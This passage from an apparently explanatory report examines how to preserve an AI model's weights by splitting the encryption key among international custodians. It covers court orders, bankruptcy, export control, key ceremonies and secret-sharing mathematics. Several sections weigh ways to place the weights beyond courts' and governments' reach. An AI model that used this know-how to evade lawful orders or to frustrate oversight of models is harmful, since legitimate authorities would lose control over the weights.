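The appeals court upheld the contempt finding because the Andersons still controlled the trust. As its "protectors", they could appoint new trustees and certify conclusively that no event of duress had occurred. They had earlier obtained more than $1 million from the trust to pay taxes. When the government revealed that they were protectors, they immediately tried to resign, which the judges took as a sign that they knew the role gave them control.

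A person who truly cannot comply with a court order has a defence to civil contempt, but the Ninth Circuit required the person to prove it and set an especially high burden of proof for trusts like this one. The court did not decide whether people who deliberately arranged their own inability to comply can use the defence.

The trust still kept a good deal of money out of reach. Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis* reports that a separate suit against the trustee ended in 2002, when the trustee turned over $1.2 million, and that a $26.6 million judgment against the couple still stands. Foreign custodians may well protect a deposit from an American court, but the depositor's directors could go to jail in the meantime.

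A depositor who wants to plead impossibility truthfully must give up control early and completely. It should have no right to recall shares, appoint custodians or decide whether a court order counts as duress. Keeping a right to veto releases is also risky. The judges suggested that a court cannot use purely negative powers to repatriate assets, but it could order the depositor to veto every reconstruction, which would have the same effect as destroying the model for as long as the veto lasted.

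The depositor's purpose also matters. The Andersons described their trust as asset protection, and the judges held that against them. A depositor who sets up custody before any dispute, for stated reasons of preservation, has a better case than one who advertises it as proof against courts. However, a depositor who gives up control and later learns that the model is dangerous will be unable to order its destruction.

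### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to delete algorithms and the data behind them. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had used photos from its storage app to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos and confirm the deletion under oath. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Private litigants have asked for the same remedy against much larger systems. In its 2023 copyright complaint against OpenAI, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models trained on its articles.

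An order like Everalbum's would cover a deposited copy if it applied to every model built with the disputed data. The depositor could not truthfully omit the deposit from its sworn statement, and it would have to recall or destroy the shares if it had kept the right to do so. Custodians in the United States might also have to comply, because such orders commonly extend to a company's agents and to anyone who knowingly helps it disobey. The order would be much harder to enforce against a custodian in Nairobi with no American business.

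To destroy the model, a court needs only five of the seven custodians to destroy their shares under a 3-of-7 rule, four under 4-of-7 and three under 5-of-7. A depositor who raises the threshold to guard against theft therefore makes destruction by court order easier. Under a 5-of-7 rule, no government should have power over more than two custodians.

A depositor might reasonably think that some of these orders should be obeyed, such as those against a company that trained a model on children's data. Making custody more resistant to bad orders also makes good orders harder to enforce.

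### When the depositor becomes insolvent

Under American bankruptcy law, the estate includes everything the debtor owns, wherever it is and whoever holds it. If the depositor still owns the deposited copy, the depositor's bankruptcy trustee can demand the copy from the custodians or sell the right to it. Many other countries recognise foreign bankruptcies, so custodians abroad might not be able to ignore the trustee.

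A contract that transfers the deposit to a foundation when the depositor goes bankrupt probably won't work, because American law generally disregards clauses triggered by bankruptcy. The transfer has to happen earlier, while the depositor is financially healthy. A bankruptcy trustee can reverse a gift made within two years before the bankruptcy if the depositor was already insolvent. The period is ten years for a trust that the depositor set up for its own benefit to frustrate creditors.

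The cleanest arrangement is for the depositor to give the foundation ownership of the deposited copy at the start, along with a licence to any secrets and copyrights needed to keep and eventually use it. If the depositor became insolvent, creditors would still get the copy of the weights it had kept. They might object that the foundation's copy lowers the price of theirs, but this objection is weaker if the foundation must keep the model secret while it has commercial value.

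A trustee can also reject a contract under which both sides still have duties, such as an agreement to store shares for a yearly fee. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that rejection is a breach and does not cancel rights already granted. The foundation's licence should therefore survive, but the fees would end and unpaid custodians could stop storing their shares. If the custodians contract with the foundation instead, the depositor's trustee cannot reject those contracts.

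### When a custodian becomes insolvent

When a custodian fails, the foundation needs to get the share back before a liquidator clears the office or wipes the computers. Partly because of failures like Prime Trust's, lawmakers have written rules for recovering digital money from failed custodians, but most of these rules are poorly suited to a share.

| Rule | What it requires | Whether it would cover a share |
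|---|---|---|
| European Union, Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation | Custodians keep clients' assets apart from their own, and creditors have no claim on them | Probably not, since a share is not a crypto-asset |
| New York regulator's 2023 guidance | Custodians record and hold customers' virtual currency separately | No, it applies only to virtual currency |
| US Uniform Commercial Code, Article 8 | Financial assets that a broker or bank holds in a securities account do not belong to it | Perhaps, if the bank agrees to treat the share as a financial asset and a court accepts it as property |
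| Swiss bankruptcy law since 2021 | Anyone with a legal or contractual right to data in a bankrupt's hands can demand access to it or its return | Yes, on its ordinary meaning |

The Swiss rule fits best because it covers data in general. Elsewhere, a share's legal status is awkward because it is a number that anyone can copy, and courts have often been reluctant to treat information as property.

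A low-tech solution is to write the share on a physical object that belongs to the foundation, such as a steel plate or a drive in a sealed, numbered bag. The custodian then stores someone else's goods, as a warehouse does, and the law on such storage is old and fairly uniform. The label should name the owner and explain how to return the bag, since if the custodian becomes insolvent, its liquidator may not know what secret sharing is. The custodian should not copy the share into its own systems, where its creditors or a buyer of its computers might find it.

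### Export control

Sending a model to custodians abroad can be an export even if nobody pays for it. The US Export Administration Regulations cover sending controlled technology out of the country and releasing it to a foreigner inside the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting a foreigner use a model through prompts is probably not a release, but giving them access to its weights probably is.

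From January 2025 to November 2026, the regulations contained a specific control on model weights. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the rule that introduced it, which covered certain advanced models whose weights were not public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, noting that it had never been enforced. The rest of the new rule mainly covers chips and data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of late 2026, there appears to be no general US licence requirement for model weights.

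The US government can still impose an export licence requirement on a single company overnight. It did this to Anthropic by letter in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country of the Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models, and before any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. The government exempted some trusted users of Mythos on 26 June and, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

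Mayer Brown calls the letter's legal basis novel, and a customer sued to overturn the letter. The strongest objection, that answering prompts is not an export, would not help a depositor who ships the weights. That depositor could still argue that the government had not identified any controlled product that the model was needed to develop, produce or use.

The restriction on re-exports matters most for a deposit. If a similar letter covered deposited weights, the United States could object when a custodian in Zurich sent them to Nairobi, or decrypted them for someone else in Switzerland. The custodian might not accept American authority, but one with American customers or funding would hesitate to go ahead.

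Encryption makes the shipment easier. Under section 734.18 of the regulations, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending or storing technology abroad is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means of decryption.
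- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- The sender does not intentionally store it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

The sender and recipient may be the same party, so a company can keep its own encrypted files on a foreign server. Ciphertext can therefore cross borders fairly freely if the key does not go with it.

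Splitting the key makes it unclear whether the deposit meets the second condition, because no custodian alone has the means of decryption, but any four together do. The deposit qualifies if "any third party" refers to each custodian separately, but not if it refers to them collectively. The wording fits the first reading better, though it was not written with threshold custody in mind.

A separate provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Transfer of access information* (2016), requires the same permission for sending someone a key as for sending the technology, if the sender knows that sending the key would result in an unauthorised release. A single share releases nothing, and a depositor that forbids reconstruction without any necessary licence has a good argument that it does not know of any future unauthorised release. The argument is weaker if everyone expects foreign custodians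 to decrypt the weights one day regardless of what the law then requires.

Placing no more than three of the seven shares abroad would avoid the problem, but it would leave at least four in the United States, where one government could order their disclosure or destruction. A group rule that requires at least one American custodian to help recover the key has a similar flaw, since destroying the American custodians' part of the key would make the deposit unrecoverable.

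It would be better to ask the Bureau for an advisory opinion, as cloud companies did in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and to apply for a licence if the opinion is unfavourable. The request should use the current text of the regulations, because the November 2026 rule amended the part containing both provisions. Custodians' own countries also have export laws, which could apply when a share or the recovered weights leave those countries.

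### What the contracts should contain

The foundation should sign a separate contract with each custodian. The duties can be identical, but each contract should be subject to the law and courts of the custodian's own country. If all seven contracts named New York law and New York courts, a single judge could give orders about all of them, and the custodians would fail the independence test. The test should also apply to the foundation. Its board should include people from several countries, and no single person at the foundation should be able to recall the shares.

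Each custodian should promise to tell the foundation and the other custodians promptly about any demand for its share, as far as the law allows. It should check that the demand is valid, contest it where it has reasonable grounds, and hand over no more than it must. The foundation should pay the legal fees, since a custodian such as a library won't spend a year's budget defending another organization's model. Because some demands must be kept secret, the other custodians should also treat a missed check or an unexplained silence as a possible sign of compulsion.

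The contract should list the events that allow the foundation to replace a custodian, such as a merger, insolvency, a change in local law, a missed check or a new tie to another custodian. A majority of the other custodians should have to approve each replacement, to prevent the foundation from filling the group with its friends. The outgoing custodian must help the group move to new shares and then certify that it has destroyed its old one. Its duty of secrecy should continue after it leaves, because an old share can still be combined with enough other old shares to recover the secret.

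Liability is hard to set because secret weights have no market price. The European crypto rules make a custodian liable for losses it causes, up to the market value of the lost assets. Losing one share of the weights may do no damage, but losing a fourth may destroy an irreplaceable model, and no university would accept liability for the whole model. Fixed penalties are more practical, with a small sum for a loss the custodian reports at once, a larger sum for concealing a loss, and a much larger sum for deliberate disclosure. A harsh penalty for honest mistakes would encourage custodians to hide them.

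The depositor should pay the fees in advance into a fund that belongs to the foundation. If each custodian charged $20,000 a year, seven would cost $140,000, and a fund earning 3% above inflation would need about $4.7 million to pay them indefinitely. Legal disputes and replacements would add to that. The foundation should pay each custodian yearly, after the custodian has shown that it still has a working share. To keep its creditors from reclaiming the fund, the depositor should make the gift irrevocable while it can clearly afford to.

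## Creating and handing over the shares

Once the contracts are signed, someone has to create the key, split it and deliver seven shares to seven countries. The deposit should be easiest to steal during this period, because the weights and the whole key are in one place. A depositor can borrow much of the procedure from the people who guard the internet's root key. They have held key ceremonies since 2010 and publish their scripts, recordings and mishaps.

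### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has tampered with an answer, and the computer verifies the keys behind those signatures through a chain that ends at one root key. PTI, an affiliate of ICANN (the organisation that coordinates internet names), keeps the root key in hardware security modules at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, a group meets at one of the sites and uses the root key to sign the working keys for the next three months.

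PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles:

| Role | Number needed | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Runs the ceremony and holds a second key to every deposit box |
| Internal witness | 1 | Enters the safe room with the administrator and attests that everyone followed the script |
| Safe security controllers | 2 | One opens the safe with the modules, the other the safe with the deposit boxes |
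| Crypto officers | 3 of 7 | Each has a key to a deposit box containing a smartcard that helps activate the module |

Each site has its own seven officers, who are volunteers with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

PTI puts the chance that a sufficient group would collude at under one in a million, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. With two people available for each staff post, the binomial formula gives about one in three million. Like the figures for a deposit, this assumes that people turn dishonest independently, but several of these people have the same employer.

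That employer also keeps the officers' cards in its own safe. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (IANA, 2025) gives the PIN for every card, 11223344. PTI could therefore drill open three boxes and use the root key without the officers, although witnesses and cameras should reveal it. Davies (2020) explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the design mainly guards against undetected access, because PTI can replace the root key if it detects a theft. Replacing a model's weights would not disable a stolen copy, so custodians of a deposit should take their shares home.

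PTI encrypts backup copies of the root key and splits the key that decrypts them among seven other outsiders, any five of whom can reconstruct it. These recovery key share holders keep their shares on cards in sealed bags, stored in bank deposit boxes or somewhere similar. PTI needs them only if all its modules fail, so they are the closest equivalent to custodians of a deposit.

Every ceremony follows a written script. PTI streams the ceremony live and records any departure from the script. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* includes the original and annotated scripts, footage from three cameras, the signing computer's operating system with its hash, and the logs.

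When the group creates a new root key, the administrator announces its hash to the witnesses. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) then requires the group to make two backups for each site and to test a backup by restoring it onto every other module in the building. Couriers, who should not travel together, take the other site's backups to that site. The key cannot enter service until every package has arrived, and if anyone loses track of a package in transit, PTI must treat the key as compromised.

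### The jammed safe and the pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff tried to upgrade the lock on a safe, and the safe would not open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, slowed by the safe's defences against drilling. The ceremony took place four days late. The delay did no harm because nobody needed the new signatures until April.

Each site keeps all its modules, including the spares, in one safe and all the officers' cards in another, so a failed lock on either safe leaves no backup at that site. The real backups were the second site and the weeks to spare. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) named Culpeper as a possible fallback, though moving the ceremony there would have meant summoning a different set of officers.

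The pandemic disrupted the next ceremony, planned for Culpeper in April. A 3-of-7 rule still works with four officers absent, but closed borders could keep all seven away. Davies calls having roles dispersed worldwide "basically your worst enemy" in such an emergency. PTI moved the ceremony to El Segundo, and four officers sent their credentials to four ICANN staff members in the Los Angeles area. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, only seven people attended in person, and they produced nine months of signatures instead of three. All seven worked for ICANN or PTI. The officers watched by video and could interrupt.

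When PTI first proposed using the credentials without the officers present, Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Confidence seems to have survived, but the objection has merit, because for that day one organisation and its affiliate had everything needed to use the key. *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan* (Pavez, 2020) announced a similar ceremony for February 2021.

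Remote supervision is a reasonable substitute when the key is used only for signing, since the officers can see what is signed and PTI can replace the key later. But in a deposit, sending four shares to one organisation's employees would give that organisation the model. The contracts should forbid sending shares this way, even in an emergency, and each custodian should name a deputy who could attend instead.

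Custodians can usually wait for borders to reopen, because a deposit does not need new signatures every three months. The first ceremony is the exception, since a depositor that is running out of money may not last that long. Such a depositor should schedule the ceremony early enough to allow for a delay.

### A procedure for depositing a model

This example again uses the 2-terabyte model, with a 4-of-7 rule and a single encryption key. The seven custodians meet at the depositor's premises, which have two computers with no network connection. Outside witnesses have already checked the software.

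1. The depositor fixes the list of files: the weights, the code that runs them, the tables that turn text into numbers, the settings, the documentation, and some test prompts with the model's answers. Nobody changes a file after this.
2. The first computer calculates a hash of each file and one hash of the whole list. Changing a single character in any file would change both. The witnesses write down the final hash.
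3. The same computer creates the key and the random numbers for splitting it, combining its own random numbers with some that each custodian brings.
4. It encrypts the files, along with a small separate test file, and hashes the ciphertext.
5. It splits the key into seven shares and erases the key.
6. The second computer rebuilds the key from the shares and uses it to open the test file, several times with different custodians. It then decrypts the full ciphertext once and compares the hashes with those from step 2.
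7. Staff copy the recovered files to a clean drive and destroy the memory and drives of both computers in front of the witnesses.
8. Each custodian seals its share in a numbered tamper-evident bag, signs the bag and takes it home by a separate route.
9. The depositor runs the recovered copy on the test prompts, with a witness present, and then erases that copy.
10. Once all seven custodians confirm that their bags arrived intact, the depositor sends out the ciphertext. Every recipient checks its hash.
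11. The foundation publishes the record: the script with all departures marked, the software, the hashes, the bag numbers and the footage.

Four tests in step 6 are enough to check all 35 possible groups of four custodians. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can rebuild the key with each of the other four in turn. In Shamir's scheme, three shares and the key determine the curve, so if all four tests produce the same key, all seven shares must lie on the same curve.

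Sending the ciphertext last follows PTI's rule that a new key stays out of service until every package has arrived. If a bag disappears on the way to Nairobi, the depositor can discard the ciphertext and start again with a new key, leaving the missing share as part of a key that decrypts nothing. If the ciphertext had been sent first, the depositor could not be sure of getting every copy back.

The footage can expose shares written on paper or steel, and anyone with a recording that showed four of them could reconstruct the key. PTI's shares are on smartcards, so a camera can't read them.

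### The hour when the key is whole

Reading 2 terabytes of weights at a gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. The key has to exist in one piece during the encryption and again during the test decryption, a little over an hour in total. During that time, the key and the unencrypted weights are in the same room, and the threshold scheme does not protect either of them.

The key is easier to steal than the weights. Copying the weights takes half an hour and a large drive, but the key is only 32 bytes, or 64 typed characters, and fits in one photograph. Someone who kept the key could also decrypt any custodian's ciphertext without anyone else's help, even decades after the depositor had closed.

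A malicious program is harder to detect than a dishonest person because it could choose a key that its author can predict and still pass every test in step 6. It could also make the splitting numbers predictable, so that anyone able to predict them could work out the key from a single share. The custodians' own random numbers protect against both attacks, as long as the program actually uses them.

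To check that it does, the custodians can have the computer carry out steps 3 and 5 ten times before any encryption, with fresh random numbers each time. In each run, the computer prints a hash of its own random numbers before it receives the custodians', and a hash of the resulting key and shares afterwards. The custodians then roll dice to pick nine runs, and the computer reveals every number in those nine so that they can be checked on other machines. The tenth run provides the real key. A program that cheated in one run would have a one-in-ten chance of going undetected. Doing a hundred runs and checking all but one would reduce that to one in a hundred.

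This does not protect against a hidden transmitter or an employee who memorises what they see. The defences against those are cruder and consist of leaving phones outside, buying the computers from a randomly chosen shop, and never leaving anyone alone with them.

### How a custodian can check its share

The tests in step 6 rely on the depositor's second computer, but a custodian may prefer to check its share on its own machine, without showing it to anybody. *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) addresses the problem of a faulty dealer, where the dealer is whoever creates the shares. Such a dealer could hand out shares that don't fit together, so that different groups would recover different secrets, perhaps without noticing. Feldman's solution is a share that "proves its own validity".

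In the small example from earlier, the dealer's formula was 42 + 7x + 11x² modulo 97, and custodian 2's share was 3. The check uses powers of 16 modulo 389, as in the threshold signing example.

1. The dealer raises 16 to the power of each number in the formula (42, 7 and 11) and publishes the results, 25, 171 and 344.
2. Custodian 2 raises 16 to the power of its own share and gets 206.
3. Its share should equal 42 + 7·2 + 11·4. Adding exponents means multiplying powers, so the custodian works out 25 × 171² × 344⁴ from the published numbers. The answer is also 206, so the share is on the curve.

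If the share had been 4 by mistake, the second step would have given 184 and the check would have failed. With realistically large numbers, the custodian learns that its share is valid but not what the secret is. All the custodians must have the same published numbers, or a dealer could use a different curve for each of them. In *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, Chen and Lindell therefore have the participants send one another what they received and stop if anything differs.

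The published 25 is a disguised version of the secret. Chen and Lindell consider this harmless for signing keys, where that number is the public key, which everyone is supposed to see. For a deposit it is a serious drawback, because a large quantum computer could recover the secret from the number, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 might allow this too. Anyone who recovered the secret would have the key to the weights, however strong the AES encryption was.

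Pedersen's *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* avoids this by mixing a second set of random numbers into the published ones. Every possible secret then fits the published numbers equally well, so fewer than *k* custodians learn nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computing power. Each custodian has to store two numbers instead of one. The method relies on a hard mathematical problem only to stop the dealer from cheating. To cheat, the dealer would have to solve it by the time of the ceremony, and solving it thirty years later would reveal nothing about the key.

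Pedersen's method is the better choice for a deposit. A simpler alternative is to rely on the four witnessed recoveries and give each custodian a hash of its share, so that the custodian can later check whether the share has changed. That is probably enough if the custodians trust the second computer.

### One dealer or several

In the procedure above, the first computer is a trusted dealer, because it creates the whole key and everyone relies on it to delete the key afterwards. PTI's modules are also trusted dealers for the root key's backups. A module creates the backup key and exports it in shares, so that no person or organisation ever holds the whole key.

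Distributed key generation creates the shares without a dealer. Suppose three of the five custodians in the small example secretly choose the numbers 20, 60 and 59. Each makes a curve whose height at zero is its number, and gives each of the five custodians a different point on that curve. Every custodian then adds the heights of the three points it received. The totals lie on a new curve whose height at zero is 20 + 60 + 59 = 139, or 42 modulo 97. The five custodians now hold shares of 42, which none of them has seen.

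The custodians can check each curve by Feldman's method, but this doesn't prevent two tricks. The last participant to publish a number can see the others' numbers and choose its own to influence the result. Chen and Lindell prevent this by making everyone commit to a choice before anyone reveals one. A participant might also publish a number that cancels out the others and leaves a key only it knows. The signing software *frost-core 3.0.0* therefore makes each participant prove that it knows the secret behind its own number.

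For signing, this removes the period when the whole key is exposed in one place, because the participants never need to assemble it. It helps much less with a deposit. An ordinary cipher such as AES needs its whole key to encrypt a file, so the custodians would instead create a public key together, and the depositor would use it to encrypt the AES key. The AES key would still exist in one piece on the depositor's computer, next to the weights.

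The encrypted AES key would also be only as safe as the public-key method that encrypts it. The security of RSA and elliptic-curve encryption is in doubt, and ML-KEM was not designed for threshold decryption.

A single dealer therefore seems better for one model. Distributed generation is more attractive for a company that retires several models a year, because the company can add each new model under the existing public key without flying in seven people. But this approach would need a quantum-resistant method that the custodians can operate jointly, and every model would depend on the same shares.

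### Proving that the deposit is the promised model

Even a ceremony carried out without error could preserve the wrong file. The depositor might choose an old version by mistake, or deliberately substitute a less valuable model and withhold the valuable one.

The most direct check is to compare hashes. The depositor's servers calculate the hash of the weights they are running for customers, and a witness compares it with the hash from step 2. If the two match, the files are identical. But companies often compress a model or divide it among many machines before serving it, which changes the files and their hashes. In that case, the witness has to watch the conversion from the deposited files to the served ones and compare hashes at the end. The check still relies on the depositor to point to the right server.

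Running the recovered copy checks whether the deposit includes everything the model needs. Hashes can't check this, because they would all still match if a settings file had been left out. By step 9 the key is gone and the files are still on the depositor's premises, so the run exposes nothing new. If the run fails, the depositor corrects the file list and repeats the ceremony, which is tedious but much better than discovering the problem in 2060.

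To catch a deliberate substitution, the witness should choose extra prompts after the depositor announces the ciphertext's hash, and also send them to the public service from an ordinary customer account. If a substitute gave a recognisably different answer to one prompt in a hundred, 300 random prompts would expose it 95% of the time.

The answers won't match word for word even if the deposit is genuine, because models usually choose words partly at random and rounding differs between machines. A better test is to use the recovered copy to calculate the probability of the public service's answers. If the copy is the real model, those answers should be about as probable as its own. The witness also needs the hidden instructions and filters that the company adds to its public service, or it will be comparing two different products.

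If a depositor made a small, targeted change to the model, such as damaging its ability in one narrow subject, the model would probably still pass the prompt test, and only the hashes would reveal the change.

### What a witness or the model itself could verify

The ceremony gives much better evidence that the model will survive than that it will stay secret. An outside witness can verify that the deposit is recoverable by seeing four shares open the file, comparing the hashes and watching the model produce output. But the witness cannot verify that the shares are the only way to open the file, because nobody can prove that no copy of the key exists. Destroying the computers makes a leftover copy less likely, and the recordings may help investigators later, but the custodians still have to trust that no copy remains.

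When a company has promised to preserve a model, the survival of the weights matters most, but the model can't easily check it. It can't read its own weights, so it has no trusted hash to compare against. The company controls any hashing tool it gives the model, and it could fake any footage, documents or messages from custodians that it shows the model.

The model could still review the script and the software for mistakes, and point out that two custodians have the same donor. With access to the web, it could look for the ciphertext's hash on all seven custodians' own sites, which would be harder to fake than one document. Custodians could also sign their statements digitally. If their public keys had been widely published for years before the company trained the model, the model might have memorized them and could check the signatures itself.

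The company also chooses the training data, so even this is not proof. But the company would have to plan the deception years ahead and keep it consistent across everything the model reads, which is much harder than writing a false sentence in a prompt. Later models would have more evidence, since they could learn from public records whether the company and its custodians had kept their promises to earlier models.

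## Keeping the shares usable for decades

Suppose the seven custodians lock away their shares after the first ceremony and nobody checks on them for 50 years. If each custodian has a 2% chance of losing its share in any given year, a 4-of-7 deposit has about a 78% chance of being lost by the end. The calculation assumes that custodians lose their shares independently:

1. A share survives one year with a probability of 0.98, and 50 years with a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%. Each custodian therefore has a 63.6% chance of losing its share at some point.
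2. Losing any four shares is enough to lose the deposit. With 63.6% as *p*, the one-period formula gives 27.6% for exactly four lost shares, 28.9% for five, 16.8% for six and 4.2% for all seven, or about 78% in total.

Someone should check the shares every year and replace any that are missing. The secret would then become unrecoverable only if four custodians lost their shares in the same year. The probability of that is 0.00053% in any one year and about 0.03% over 50 years.

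| Missing shares replaced | Chance of losing the deposit in 50 years |
|---|---|
| Never | 78% |
| Every 10 years | 12% |
| Every 5 years | 2.3% |
| Every year | 0.03% |

One event that destroyed four shares at once would defeat even yearly checks, so the true risk is higher than the last row suggests.

Stolen shares also accumulate over time, and replacing lost shares does not prevent this. If a thief has a 1% chance of copying each custodian's share in any year, the chance of collecting four shares within 50 years is 28%. If shares from different years did not work together, the thief would need to copy four in the same year, and the 50-year chance would fall to 0.002%.

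### Renewing the shares without changing the key

Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995), in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, describe how custodians can make old shares incompatible with new ones. They divide the life of the secret into periods. At the start of each period, the custodians add fresh shares of zero to the shares they already hold:

1. Each custodian draws a random curve of the same degree as the original, but with a height of zero at x = 0.
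2. It privately sends every other custodian the height of this curve at that custodian's position.
3. Each custodian adds all the heights it has received, and the one from its own curve, to its share.
4. It erases the old share and the heights.

In the small 3-of-5 example, the key was 42 and all arithmetic was modulo 97. If the five new curves add up to 5x + 2x², the shares change as follows:

| Custodian | Old share | Added | New share |
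|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| 3 | 65 | 33 | 1 |
| 4 | 52 | 52 | 7 |
| 5 | 61 | 75 | 39 |

The first three custodians recover the key as before: 3·67 − 3·21 + 1 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. A thief who copied the shares 60 and 3 before the renewal and the share 1 afterwards gets 3·60 − 3·3 + 1 = 172, which is 75 modulo 97 and not the key. Every custodian contributes a curve because anyone who knew the whole change could turn an old share into a new one.

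Under a 4-of-7 rule, the method protects the key if a thief compromises no more than three custodians in any period. Herzberg and colleagues count a custodian compromised during a renewal toward the limit for both the old period and the new one, so custodians should check for intruders before each renewal.

A dishonest custodian could destroy the deposit during a renewal. If its curve had a height of 5 at x = 0 instead of zero, the key would become 47. The new shares would be consistent with each other, so nobody would notice until the recovered key failed to open the ciphertext. Feldman's check detects this because the published number for the height must be 16 to the power of zero, which is 1. Pedersen's version is again safer for a deposit, because if someone later solved the math problem behind Feldman's check, they could work out the added curves from the published numbers and use them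 to update an old stolen share.

Someone who recorded the custodians' messages and later broke the encryption could do the same. The custodians can avoid this by exchanging the heights in person. They draw their curves at home and bring only the heights to the meeting, in sealed envelopes. A group of seven exchanges 42 short numbers. The custodians do the addition after they return, so the shares stay in their safes.

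A similar method restores a lost share. If custodian 2 loses its share, the others jointly choose a random curve whose height is zero at x = 2. Each adds the curve's height at its own position to its share and sends custodian 2 the result. The curve disguises every share except the one at position 2, so custodian 2 can calculate its own share without learning anything about the other shares.

Checked renewal is easy to get wrong. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on the existing schemes and published repairs, so custodians should use a well-reviewed program instead of commissioning a new design.

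### Moving the shares to a new group

Renewal keeps the same custodians and threshold. When custodians leave or the depositor's foundation wants a different rule, the group needs a more general method. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) provided one, in which each old custodian treats its own share as a secret and splits it among the new group.

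For example, custodians 1, 2 and 3 might transfer custody to three new custodians under a 2-of-3 rule. With a threshold of two, the scheme uses straight lines, so each old custodian picks a random line whose value at zero is its share.

| | New custodian 1 | New custodian 2 | New custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From old custodian 1 (60 + 10x) | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| From old custodian 2 (3 + 6x) | 9 | 15 | 21 |
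| From old custodian 3 (65 + 8x) | 73 | 81 | 89 |
| New share | 62 | 82 | 5 |

Each new custodian multiplies the numbers in its column by 3, −3 and 1, the multipliers that would have recovered the key, and adds the results. The first gets 3·70 − 3·9 + 73 = 256, which is 62 modulo 97. The new shares lie on the line 42 + 20x, so the first two new custodians can recover the key as 2·62 − 82 = 42. Nobody assembles the key during the handover, and only a threshold number of old custodians need to take part.

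An old custodian who splits a wrong number spoils every new share. The new custodians can guard against this using the numbers published at the first ceremony. From those, anyone can calculate that 16 to the power of custodian 1's share is 180, and check that 16 to the power of the number where custodian 1's line starts is also 180.

Later research has mostly tried to make these handovers more efficient for large groups whose members change often. CHURP, a 2019 protocol, was designed with blockchains in mind. Falk, Noble and Rabin's *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication* describes a protocol in which the amount of communication per member stays constant as the group grows. Seven custodians who meet every few years don't need the added efficiency, and the older methods are easier to check.

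### What renewal cannot undo

After shares are refreshed, enough of the old ones can still be combined to reconstruct the secret. Herzberg and colleagues write that custodians should "safely" erase old shares, but a custodian cannot prove that it has done so. Even if it crushes a smartcard in front of witnesses, nobody can tell whether it copied the share first. A card built never to reveal its share makes copying harder, but this means relying on the card's maker.

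Custodians who keep their old shares cancel the benefit of renewing them. A thief who breaks into such a custodian in year 30 also gets its shares from every earlier period, and can combine them with shares stolen in year 10 or year 45 from other custodians who kept theirs. If all seven keep every share, the chance of exposure in the example rises from 0.002% back to 28%.

However, security does not depend on every departing custodian being honest about erasing their old share. Under a 4-of-7 rule, once four of the seven erase their shares, the other three cannot open the deposit with theirs. But if four keep their shares, resharing has only added a second group of people who can open the deposit.

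Re-encrypting the weights under a new key doesn't solve the problem either, because anyone with a copy of the old ciphertext and four old shares could still read the model. Storing the ciphertext with organisations that hold no shares would partly help, since four former custodians would still have to obtain a copy, but it would also make access harder for the legitimate custodians.

### A share in an unknown bank

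PTI has already lost track of one of the seven shares that protect the root key's backups. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky received it at the first ceremony in 2010 and confirmed every year that it was safe. He died in April 2021, and Davies, who heads the team responsible for the root key, described what followed at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021).

The team had no emergency contact for Kaminsky and found his relatives through their interviews with the press. His parents knew about his role but not where he kept the share, since he was supposed to keep the location private. He had been living in San Francisco, but the family eventually worked out that the share was probably in a deposit box in New York. Settling his estate took many months. His family then flew to New York, and the bank drilled open the box. The share was inside, still in its sealed bag.

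Davies said four of the seven shares were enough for a recovery, so the team could wait. PTI's current rules require five, which would have left room for only one more loss. Issuing a new set would have required all seven holders to travel during the pandemic.

When a custodian is an institution, the only employee who knows where the share is may retire or be made redundant, so each custodian should name two people who know the location. Steve Crocker, a former chairman of ICANN's board, suggested at the workshop that holders record their locations and split that record too, so that several people would have to cooperate to read it. This seems worth copying, since the record could be renewed by post and leaking it would be less serious than leaking the shares.

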